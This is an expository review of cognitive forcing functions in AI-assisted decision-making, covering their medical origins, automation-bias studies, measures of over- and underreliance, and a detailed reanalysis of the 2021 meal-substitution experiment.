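# Cognitive Forcing Functions in AI-Assisted Decision-Making

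## What cognitive forcing functions are and where they came from

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a person's quick acceptance of an answer at the moment of decision and requires or prompts them to reason. Doctors developed the idea to guard against their own diagnostic errors. Researchers in human-computer interaction later applied it to software that gives advice from artificial intelligence (AI), to keep people from agreeing with the AI when it is wrong.

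For example, a radiologist reading a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, has to assign it a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious such an image looks. In the ordinary version of her software, the AI's category is already on the screen when the image opens, perhaps with a line of explanation. She looks, sees nothing that conflicts with it, and clicks to confirm. In a version with a forcing step, she has to enter her own category before the AI's appears. If the two differ, she has to choose between them. The AI is equally accurate in both versions, but in the second she forms a view of the image before she sees the suggestion.

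Researchers use "reliance" to describe whether her final decision follows the AI's advice. If she confirms the AI's category when it is wrong, she has overrelied, and the forcing step is meant to make this rarer. But the step can also cause underreliance, because once she has recorded her own answer, she may keep it when the AI is right and she is wrong. The two effects can cancel out, so a hospital's radiologists could accept fewer wrong suggestions and still make no more correct decisions than before. A study that reports only how many wrong suggestions people accept therefore doesn't show whether they make more correct decisions.

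### The main designs

Experimenters usually compare a forcing step with a simple explanation interface, which shows the AI's advice and its explanation at once and requires only a click. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, the version without forcing has just a "Proceed" button. The forcing step comes in several forms. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which brought the medical term into research on AI advice, drew the first three below from earlier work.

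- In a decide-first design the person records an answer, then sees the AI's advice and may revise. The target is anchoring, the pull that the first answer a person sees exerts on the final one.
- In a delay design the advice appears only after a set wait. The hope is that the person forms a guess in the meantime and then checks the advice against it.
- In an on-request design the advice stays hidden until the person asks for it. Somebody who asked for an explanation may be readier to read it, and people sometimes dig in against advice they did not want, a reaction that psychologists call reactance.
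- A partial explanation leaves something out for the person to work out. The software might list what the AI found in the image and leave the radiologist to draw the conclusion.
- The software can also put a question in the way. Before she confirms, the radiologist might have to type what else could account for the shadow in the image.

These designs differ considerably in how much they require of the user. The on-request design lets an impatient user click immediately and get the ordinary interface, while the decide-first design requires every user to enter a decision before seeing the AI's. But none of them can force the user to think. Even with the decide-first design, a radiologist in a hurry can enter any category just to see the AI's.

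### Forcing strategies in medicine

The phrase comes from emergency medicine. Pat Croskerry, a professor of emergency medicine at Dalhousie University in Canada, set out the idea in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He argued that thinking errors cause most wrong diagnoses in emergency departments, and that doctors can prevent many of them. A teaching note on the paper from the University of Maryland School of Medicine gives the classic example of a doctor who mistakes a brain injury for drunkenness. The patient is confused and unsteady, and the doctor has seen many drunk patients that month, so drunkenness seems a good enough explanation that nobody orders a scan.

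Croskerry's remedy was metacognition, or watching one's own thinking. A doctor who knows that drunkenness is a tempting diagnosis can, for instance, adopt a rule never to settle on it before ruling out a head injury. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) describes rules for error-prone situations in general and rules for a single clinical setting where a particular bias often occurs. A checklist serves the same purpose by making the doctor go through a fixed set of possibilities, as does a diagnostic time-out, a planned pause to reconsider the diagnosis before acting on it. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) included forcing functions among the important concepts in their review of methods for reducing bias in medicine. They also reviewed the obstacles to changing how people think, many of which are biases themselves.

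The term means something different in software than it did in medicine. Croskerry's strategies were habits that a doctor had to acquire and then remember to use. Buçinca and colleagues instead distinguish forcing functions, which act while a decision is being made, from educational strategies, such as courses and simulations that teach clinicians about bias in the hope of better decisions later. A trained doctor must recognise, in the middle of a busy shift, that she is in one of the situations the course warned about, and quick thinking tends to skip that recognition. A step built into the software appears whether or not she has noticed the danger.

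The medical evidence seems more mixed than Buçinca and colleagues suggest when they read it as favouring forcing steps during a decision over training beforehand. According to the 2020 emergency-medicine review, one experimenter found that training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors on computer-based cases. The same review reports a randomised trial in which training about bias helped mental health professionals diagnose bipolar disorder in children, and a study in which a mnemonic checklist improved medical students' decisions. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) describes an experiment, not fully randomised, in which final-year students who had learned about bias outperformed those who had not. Both training and checklists have therefore sometimes helped, mostly on written cases, but these studies do not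 provide a fair comparison of the two.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a more direct check, a randomised trial of a forcing tool for doctors, with no AI involved. The tool was a checklist based on the word SLOW: S for "Sure?", L for "Look / Lacking / Link", O for "Opposite" (consider the opposite of your answer) and W for "Worst case scenario". The researchers wrote ten short clinical cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias, and gave them online to medical students and doctors of every grade. A random half of the volunteers got a short introduction to SLOW and had to complete an on-screen checklist after each case before they could go on. The other half solved the same cases without it. A clock counted upwards to create some time pressure.

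The checklist made no measurable difference. Doctors who used it got 2.8 cases right on average, against 3.1 in the control group (P = 0.49). The trial's designers had planned for about 168 participants and recruited 300, but roughly three-quarters of these gave up early or gave unusable answers, which left 76 according to the paper's text and 74 according to its table. A trial this small can easily miss a real benefit, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 of a case worse to 0.45 of a case better, so even a gain of half a case in ten fits poorly with the data.

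In the trial, the group with the checklist took 1,472 seconds in total and the control group took 1,359. This difference was well within chance, so the tool, called SLOW, did not reliably slow people down. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants simply clicked through it. In separate interviews, 20 students and doctors talked through the cases aloud, and those who used the tool liked it. The researchers judged that it made their thinking more careful and their treatment plans safer, but did not make their first diagnoses more accurate. Talking aloud already slows people down, as the researchers point out, which may explain why the interview results looked so much better than the trial's. When AI researchers adopted the idea from medicine, it had a plausible rationale but rather little evidence to support it.

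### Fast and slow thinking, and why explanations were not enough

Cognitive forcing functions are based on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic and runs on habit and rules of thumb. System 2 is slow, analytic and takes effort. People make most daily decisions with System 1 and mostly do fine, but its shortcuts fail in predictable ways. Croskerry and Nimmo (2011) recommended the model to doctors as a way to improve everyday decisions, against what they called a general nihilism about whether people can change how they think. On this account, a forcing function interrupts System 1 when an answer feels good enough and brings in System 2 to check it. Buçinca and colleagues adopted this account but cautioned that quick pattern recognition is also a large part of expertise, so the aim cannot be to think slowly about everything.

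Buçinca and colleagues used the theory to explain why AI explanations had mostly failed to prevent overreliance in the experiments they reviewed. Designers of AI tools had expected that people who could see why the software reached its answer would notice bad reasons and reject the answer. The experiments covered tasks such as choosing medical treatments, spotting fake reviews and predicting loan defaults. People with an AI usually did better than people alone and worse than the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, people who had its explanations still decided worse on average than they would have without the AI.

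This expectation depends on the radiologist working through each explanation and testing it against the image. Buçinca and colleagues argue that she mostly does not, because evaluating every explanation is hard work and people avoid hard work. Instead, she forms a general rule about the AI over a run of cases ("it's usually right") and applies it. The mere presence of an explanation can then raise her opinion of the AI, the way a long answer can sound better informed than a short one. If they are right, better explanations will not help much, because the problem is how people use them. So they kept the explanations and changed the interaction around them, in an experiment that tested decide-first, delay and on-request designs.

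In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) objects to the common reading of dual-process theory in which hasty thinking causes most diagnostic errors and slower thinking would prevent them. In the studies he draws on, gaps in knowledge, which a time-out cannot fill, contribute to wrong diagnoses about as much as biases do, and methods that aim only at bias have had inconsistent results.

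Sánchez also objects that many explanations are approximations that a second procedure computes after the AI has made its prediction. They do not reproduce the AI's actual computation, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A radiologist who engages System 2 and studies such an explanation closely may therefore be studying an inaccurate account of the prediction. Forcing people to think helps only where thinking can uncover the error. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is easier when the AI marks a spot in an image, which the radiologist can inspect, than when it offers a fluent diagnosis that takes as much reasoning to check as to produce, though nobody has tested this directly. Other researchers agree that people often skip the check, but think they do so because they don't expect the benefit to justify the effort.

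### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but that the experimenters had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

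| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the system's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow the system when it overstated how suspicious an image was.

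The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones but has no column for radiologists reading alone. It therefore shows how closely their answers varied with the suggestion, but not how much better they would have done without it. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that trained specialists are susceptible, but gives little evidence of how much harm this does in a working clinic.

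*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) provides the missing comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI, and in some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group is a small sample. The very experienced readers resisted the AI's false marks here but did not resist its errors in the mammogram study, so how much expertise protects people is unsettled.

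An AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service reviewed 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. A question that appears when a radiologist is about to accept a finding can't help in these cases, because there is no finding to accept. A decide-first design at least has her search the whole image before she learns that the AI found nothing.

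Training also did not fully protect physicians from errors in AI advice in a trial of 44 physicians that Sánchez reviews. All of them had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some received advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with serious errors planted in three of six cases. They reasoned less accurately than those who received the model's unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the course helped somewhat.

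Most people now get AI advice from a chatbot that they can consult or ignore. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this situation in three experiments, reported in the preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They observed what they call "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, and they propose adding AI to dual-process theory as a "System 3". Their data are useful even to readers who doubt the need for a third system, because the experiments measured reliance in the ordinary sense.

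In the first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately and a right answer that takes some work. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Ten cents comes to mind, but the answer is five cents. A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot beside the puzzle, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident rationale, on others.

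People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. With the chatbot available, they got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was faulty. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed faulty advice 79.8 percent of the time. That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the planted error was the wrong answer people tend to give to such puzzles unaided, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have been wrong anyway. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better estimate of the harm done by the faulty advice.

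The same results show why overreliance and overall accuracy should be considered separately. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, so people's overall accuracy with it was roughly the average of 71.0 and 31.5 percent, or about 51 percent, compared with 45.8 percent when they worked alone. People accepted a great deal of wrong advice but probably still did slightly better overall with the chatbot. If so, a forcing step that eliminated overreliance by discouraging them from using the chatbot at all would have made them less accurate.

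The chatbot clearly damaged people's sense of how well they were doing. Their average confidence was 77.0 out of 100 with the chatbot and 65.3 without, and it was not significantly lower for people who had received more faulty answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice also made people less willing to admit that they did not know, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned a reward. The experimenters had picked questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and no one has tested whether the effect is as large with a mostly reliable AI.

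Shaw and Nave's other two experiments offer evidence on whether more thinking would help. In the second, with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. If hurry shuts off System 2, as the dual-process account claims, these people should have followed more bad advice. They solved fewer puzzles, but once they had opened the chat, they followed faulty advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3 against 74.6 percent). This is not a clean test of the theory, because consulting the chatbot used up some of the 30 seconds and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The result still suggests that giving people more time, without something to do in it, may not make them check the advice.

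The third experiment, with 450 people, gave half of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told that half after every puzzle whether they had been right. Among those who used the chat, rejections of faulty advice rose from 20.0 to 42.3 percent, and acceptance of accurate advice rose from 87.6 to 92.2 percent. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and both improved. Reliance was still far from fully appropriate, since people in the paid group got 45.5 percent right when the chatbot was faulty and 64.2 percent on a puzzle they solved without it. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and such feedback is rarely available outside a laboratory. A radiologist will not learn right away whether the AI was right about a mammogram, so a forcing step in her software has to make her check without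 that feedback.

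## How overreliance and trust are measured

To test a forcing step, an experimenter needs cases with known answers, AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and a record of what people did with the advice. Suppose a radiologist only has to decide whether to call each patient back for further tests, and an AI recommends for or against it. Each of her decisions falls into one of four categories.

| | She accepts the advice | She rejects the advice |
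|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Right decision | Wrong decision (underreliance) |
| The advice is wrong | Wrong decision (overreliance) | Right decision |

The overreliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that a person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of correct ones that the person rejects. If the AI is right on 75 of 100 mammograms and a radiologist accepts 60 of those 75 recommendations, her underreliance rate is 20 percent. If she also accepts 15 of the 25 wrong ones, her overreliance rate is 60 percent.

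Studies use different denominators. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) expresses each of the four cases as a share of all decisions, so the 15 accepted errors would appear as 15 percent. It also uses "over-reliance" to mean accepting a larger share of the advice than the share that is right. This radiologist accepts 75 recommendations from an AI that is right 75 times, so by that definition she does not overrely, even though she accepted most of its errors.

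### Why agreement is not the same as reliance

A radiologist who accepts a wrong AI recommendation might have made the same mistake without it. To test whether the recommendation caused the error, experimenters can ask for her answer first, then show her the recommendation and see whether she changes her answer.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) built two measures on this procedure in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Both exclude cases where the person's first answer matches the advice, because it is impossible to tell from them whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

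- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the first answer.

A perfect score on both measures is 1. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, while the rest also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The experimenters chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them.

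People without highlights switched to the AI's right answer in 29.6 percent of the cases where they had been wrong (RAIR), and kept their own right answer in 71.9 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong (RSR). With highlights, the figures were 38.9 and 69.5 percent. The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in RSR could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights reduced underreliance without making people accept more advice regardless of whether it was right. That may be right, but with standard errors of about 3 points, the experiment could easily have missed a small fall in RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered RSR compared with the conditions that had no examples.

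Recording participants' answers before showing them the AI's advice complicates research on forcing functions, because it is itself a decide-first design. People who have just committed to an answer may cling to it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why their participants switched so rarely. An experimenter who records first answers in the comparison condition therefore adds a forcing step to a condition meant to have none.

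When a dataset doesn't include people's answers from before they saw the AI's advice, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance by comparing people who had the AI with people who did not. Suppose 60 percent of readers interpret a mammogram correctly without the AI, but only 45 percent do when it gives the wrong recommendation. The advice lowered accuracy by 15 points out of a possible 60, so the estimated acceptance rate is 25 percent. This method doesn't change the task, but it gives only a group average and can't identify which readers the AI misled.

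Researchers have not settled on names for these outcomes either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, compares the labels used in different schemes. When a person starts out wrong and then accepts correct advice, one scheme calls this "correct AI reliance" and another calls it "beneficial over-reliance". The review finds little research on whether the competing measures are valid across different fields.

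Measurement is harder with chatbots. Their answers can be partly right or a matter of opinion, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, so there may be no single recommendation to accept or reject. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and checked how far the errors carried over into the final work of 77 people, who solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. They also logged clicks and keystrokes, because the final text alone doesn't show whether a person weighed the reply and was fooled or pasted it unread. Participants with high overreliance copied and pasted more and tended to skip reading the task at the start. However, the experimenters had told participants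 to use the chatbot and had set time limits that made it hard to finish without it, so the amount of overreliance they observed is probably a poor guide to ordinary use.

### From reliance to accuracy

How often a group of people decides correctly with an AI depends on three numbers: how often the AI is right, how well people do when it is right, and how well they do when it is wrong. If p is the AI's accuracy, then

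team accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

This weighted average holds for any task. With two possible answers, accuracy when the AI is right is the share of right advice that people accept, and accuracy when it is wrong is the share of wrong advice that they reject. The radiologist accepts 80 percent of right recommendations and rejects 40 percent of wrong ones, so her accuracy is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40, or 70 percent, which is lower than the 75 percent she would have reached by accepting everything.

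Suppose a forcing step lowers a user's accuracy by L points when the AI is right and raises it by G points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in a fraction p of cases, the user's overall accuracy changes by (1 − p) × G − p × L, so it improves only if G is more than p / (1 − p) times as large as L. At p = 0.5, G must be larger than L. At p = 0.75 it must be more than three times as large, and at p = 0.95 more than nineteen times.

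A forcing step might cut a user's overreliance rate from 60 to 45 percent but raise her underreliance rate from 20 to 25 percent. With an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, these changes offset each other, and her accuracy stays at 70 percent. At the same rates, with an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, her accuracy would fall from 78 to 74 percent. A paper that reported only overreliance would show the same 15-point improvement in both cases.

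The choice of p therefore matters when interpreting any experiment on forcing functions. Experimenters need enough wrong advice to measure how people respond to it, so they often make the AI much less accurate than one a hospital would buy. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right on 86 percent of reviews in general but on only 50 percent of those in the experiment. At 50 percent accuracy, the benefit of people accepting less wrong advice is cancelled out by an equal drop in how often they accept correct advice. With a more accurate AI, the same drop does more damage, so a forcing step that improves decisions in the experiment can easily make them worse. This calculation assumes that people would accept advice from both AIs at the same rates, which is doubtful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on weaker ones, so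 a forcing step may have more overreliance to remove with a better AI.

The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. A missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second appointment, so a hospital might accept lower overall accuracy to miss fewer cancers. It would then have to weight errors by how much harm they cause.

### Better discernment or more rejection

A person can accept wrong advice less often by getting better at spotting it or by rejecting more advice of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, measures these two changes separately. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to AI advice by treating the acceptance of right advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. Discernment, written d′, is the difference between the two rates after each has been converted to a z-score, its position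 on a normal curve: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). It is zero for a person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The response bias, c, measures the person's overall tendency to accept advice.

The following table uses invented numbers to apply this to the radiologist. Her overreliance rate falls from 60 to 45 percent in each of the three versions with a forcing step.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Accuracy at p = 0.75 | Accuracy at p = 0.95 |
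|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forcing step | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| General shift towards rejection | 68% | 45% | 0.59 | 64.8% | 67.4% |
| Better discernment | 80% | 45% | 0.97 | 73.8% | 78.8% |
| Some of both | 75% | 45% | 0.80 | 70.0% | 74.0% |

In the second row, the forcing step has only made her more suspicious, and she loses accuracy even with the weaker AI. In the third, she has learned to spot some of the AI's errors, perhaps because she looks at the image first, and she gains accuracy with both AIs. The last row is the break-even example from above. Her discernment has improved, but she also rejects more correct advice than before. The two effects cancel out with the weaker AI, but she loses 4 points with the more accurate one.

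Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found something close to a general shift towards rejecting the AI's advice. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help, and some always saw a second opinion too. In two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, the second opinion reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. Accuracy did not change significantly in the first experiment. Underreliance probably rose because the second opinion often contradicted the AI when the AI was right.

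When an AI is right more often than wrong, simply accepting more of its advice will raise a combined score for appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved such a score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not get better at overriding the AI when it was wrong (40.0 percent without explanations, 37.7 percent with them), and the paper warns against taking the higher score as a sign that they could tell good advice from bad.

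Schoeffer and colleagues calculate how accurately people decide when they cannot tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. If the AI is 70 percent accurate and they accept 70 percent of its advice at random, they decide correctly 58 percent of the time. Their accuracy rises steadily as they accept more advice, but it never exceeds the AI's. For these people, any forcing step that increases rejection lowers their accuracy unless it also gives them some ability to recognise errors.

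### Separating too much reliance from badly placed reliance

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from a contradiction in the usual definitions of reliance. People assisted by an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers look for the source of the loss, they mostly find people accepting the AI's errors, which suggests that they should have followed it less.

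Guo and colleagues judge decisions by the information people had when they made them. If an AI is right 95 percent of the time and nothing in the image hints at a mistake, accepting its recommendation is the best choice, even though it will be wrong in one case out of twenty. Counting accepted errors would treat that case as overreliance. Guo and colleagues instead measure how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, and compare this with how often an ideal decision-maker would. By their definition, a person overrelies only by siding with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

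They then divide a person's lost accuracy into two parts. Suppose the radiologist and the AI disagree on 20 mammograms, and the AI is right on 12 of them. Always following the AI would give 12 correct decisions, and always choosing the correct answer of the two would give 20, so her choices can add at most 8. She sides with the AI 14 times and is right in 9 of these cases. She keeps her own answer in the other 6 and is right in 3. She therefore makes 12 correct decisions, the same number as if she had always followed the AI.

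An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI 14 times would follow it in the 12 cases where it was right and in 2 where it was wrong, making 18 correct decisions. Following the AI too often therefore accounts for 2 of the 8 correct decisions the radiologist missed, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 6 come from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Making her follow the AI less often would not reduce discrimination loss unless it also helped her choose when to follow it.

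Guo and colleagues used this division to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, which led Bansal and colleagues to suspect overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on.

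The size of the discrimination loss depends on how good the ideal decision-maker is assumed to be. Guo and colleagues' main analysis in effect assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows the right answer to each question, so part of the loss may come from errors that no person could have caught. They report that a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusions. They mention forcing functions as a possible remedy for people who have a fair idea of the AI's accuracy but lack the motivation to examine each case. If so, a successful forcing function should reduce discrimination loss, but a lower acceptance rate is not evidence of that reduction.

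### What trust questionnaires measure

Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to ask about it. A typical questionnaire asks people how far they agree with a few statements. Schemmer and colleagues used four, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", each rated on a seven-point scale. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely answers to such items vary together, was high at 0.89. This shows that the items measure something in common, but not that people with high scores follow the AI's advice.

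Self-reported trust is only moderately correlated with behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's answers to a questionnaire on trust and willingness to rely on the AI with how often they followed its recommendation. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour.

People sometimes follow advice for reasons other than trusting its source. Ibrahim and colleagues mention saving time and reducing workload, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people accept advice from systems they have reservations about. A radiologist at the end of a long shift may confirm the recommendations of an AI she thinks poorly of, or overrule one she thinks highly of on an image she finds easy. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient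 for reliance, and they criticise studies that use the two words interchangeably. Some questionnaires add to the confusion by asking about reliance itself. For example, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measures "intended reliance", which is people's stated willingness to rely on a system for later decisions, and distinguishes it from actually accepting recommendations.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the word highlights changed behaviour but not trust, which was 4.40 out of 7 with highlights and 4.45 without. People who trusted the AI more were slightly more likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong, so a change in the trust score would not show that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

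The timing of the questionnaire adds to the problem. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, asked about trust once, after the last review, so they got one rating for the whole system. A radiologist might learn to doubt the AI on dense breast tissue, where tumours are hard to see, and to accept its advice elsewhere, but still give it the same rating as before.

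## The 2021 experiment that brought forcing functions to AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues measured how forcing steps affected overreliance, accuracy and trust in a single experiment. They predicted that forcing steps would help people decide better when the AI was wrong, that this would improve their decisions overall, and that people would do best on the AI's errors with the interfaces they found least acceptable. The first prediction held, the second failed, and the third has some support, but less than later summaries suggest.

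### The meal task

Participants looked at photographs of meals. One ingredient in each meal had far more carbohydrate than the others, and participants had to replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient with a similar flavour. Buçinca and colleagues chose nutrition because judges and doctors are hard to recruit for experiments, while laypeople can make reasonable decisions about food.

For each swap, participants chose an ingredient to remove and a replacement for it, each from a list of about ten options. Random guessing would get the ingredient right about 10 percent of the time and both choices right about 1 percent of the time. Choosing the replacement was much harder, because few people could identify the right one from a photograph. The correct replacement had to rank highest on a score that combined carbohydrate reduction with flavour similarity, which depended on how many flavour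 molecules the two foods shared.

The experimenters scripted the AI's advice to control how often it was wrong and in what way. The AI recognised the high-carbohydrate ingredient 75 percent of the time. Otherwise it missed that ingredient and suggested a substitute for the one with the second most carbohydrate, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. Given a plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, for instance, it might list only chicken and broccoli and recommend a substitute for the broccoli. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that the rice was missing.

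The experiment compared six interfaces:

- One had no AI, only the photograph and the two menus.
- A simple explanation interface immediately showed the ingredients that the AI had recognised and its top four replacements, each with an estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity.
- A second simple explanation interface added the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure.
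- The other three had forcing steps: a decide-first design, an on-request design with a button to click, and a delay design that showed the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds.

The three forcing designs used the same explanation as the first simple interface, so any difference in results should come from how and when people saw it. None of the interfaces asked participants to consider why the AI might be wrong, although *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes the experiment that way. Asking about possible errors is a different forcing step, so the 2021 results are not evidence that it works.

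Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 adults in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and the best performer in each of the three batches got another $3. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different interface in each block. The first question in each block was practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the remaining twelve.

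### What happened when the AI was wrong

The analysis covered 199 participants. The table gives averages adjusted for each person having used only two of the interfaces. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the two simple explanation interfaces into one group and the three forcing designs into another.

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions where the AI was wrong** | | | |
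| Chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed both of the AI's choices | – | 30% | 26% |
| **All questions** | | | |
| Chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

On questions where the AI's advice was wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient about half the time, while people with a simple explanation interface almost never did. Forcing steps recovered 19 of the 41 points lost to the wrong advice, but people would still have done far better on these questions without the AI.

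Forcing also reduced overreliance on the ingredient choice, from 64 to 48 percent (p = 0.003). The share of people who made some other mistake hardly changed, from 27 to 26 percent. So most of the people who stopped following the AI seem to have found the right ingredient, which suggests that forcing did more than make them suspicious of the AI.

For the full decision, overreliance fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This measure counts people as overreliant only if they accepted both the AI's ingredient and its replacement. By subtraction, in roughly 34 percent of the decisions made with simple explanations, people followed the AI to the wrong ingredient but chose a different replacement. The full-decision measure counts these as ordinary human errors, even though the AI had probably misled the person, so the ingredient choice seems the better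 measure of overreliance in this task. Still, the paper's main claim, that forcing significantly reduced overreliance, holds on only one of the two measures. The share of fully correct decisions did rise significantly, from 3 to 9 percent.

The effect on the meals was similar. When the AI was wrong, the average swap cut the replaced ingredient's carbohydrates by 3 percent with simple explanations, 11 percent with forcing functions and 24 percent without AI.

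### Why overall accuracy stayed the same

Across all questions, people with AI advice did better than people without it, but forcing made no significant difference. People chose the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent with simple explanations. They got both choices right 33 percent of the time with forcing and 35 percent with simple explanations.

The tables in the paper do not give accuracy on the questions where the AI was right, but the formula for team accuracy allows an estimate. Overall accuracy is 0.75 times accuracy on right advice plus 0.25 times accuracy on wrong advice. For the ingredient choice, this gives

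simple explanations: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72 percent

forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67 percent.

So forcing seems to have lowered people's accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the loss took about 3.8 points off overall accuracy and the gain added about 4.8, which gives the one-point difference in the table.

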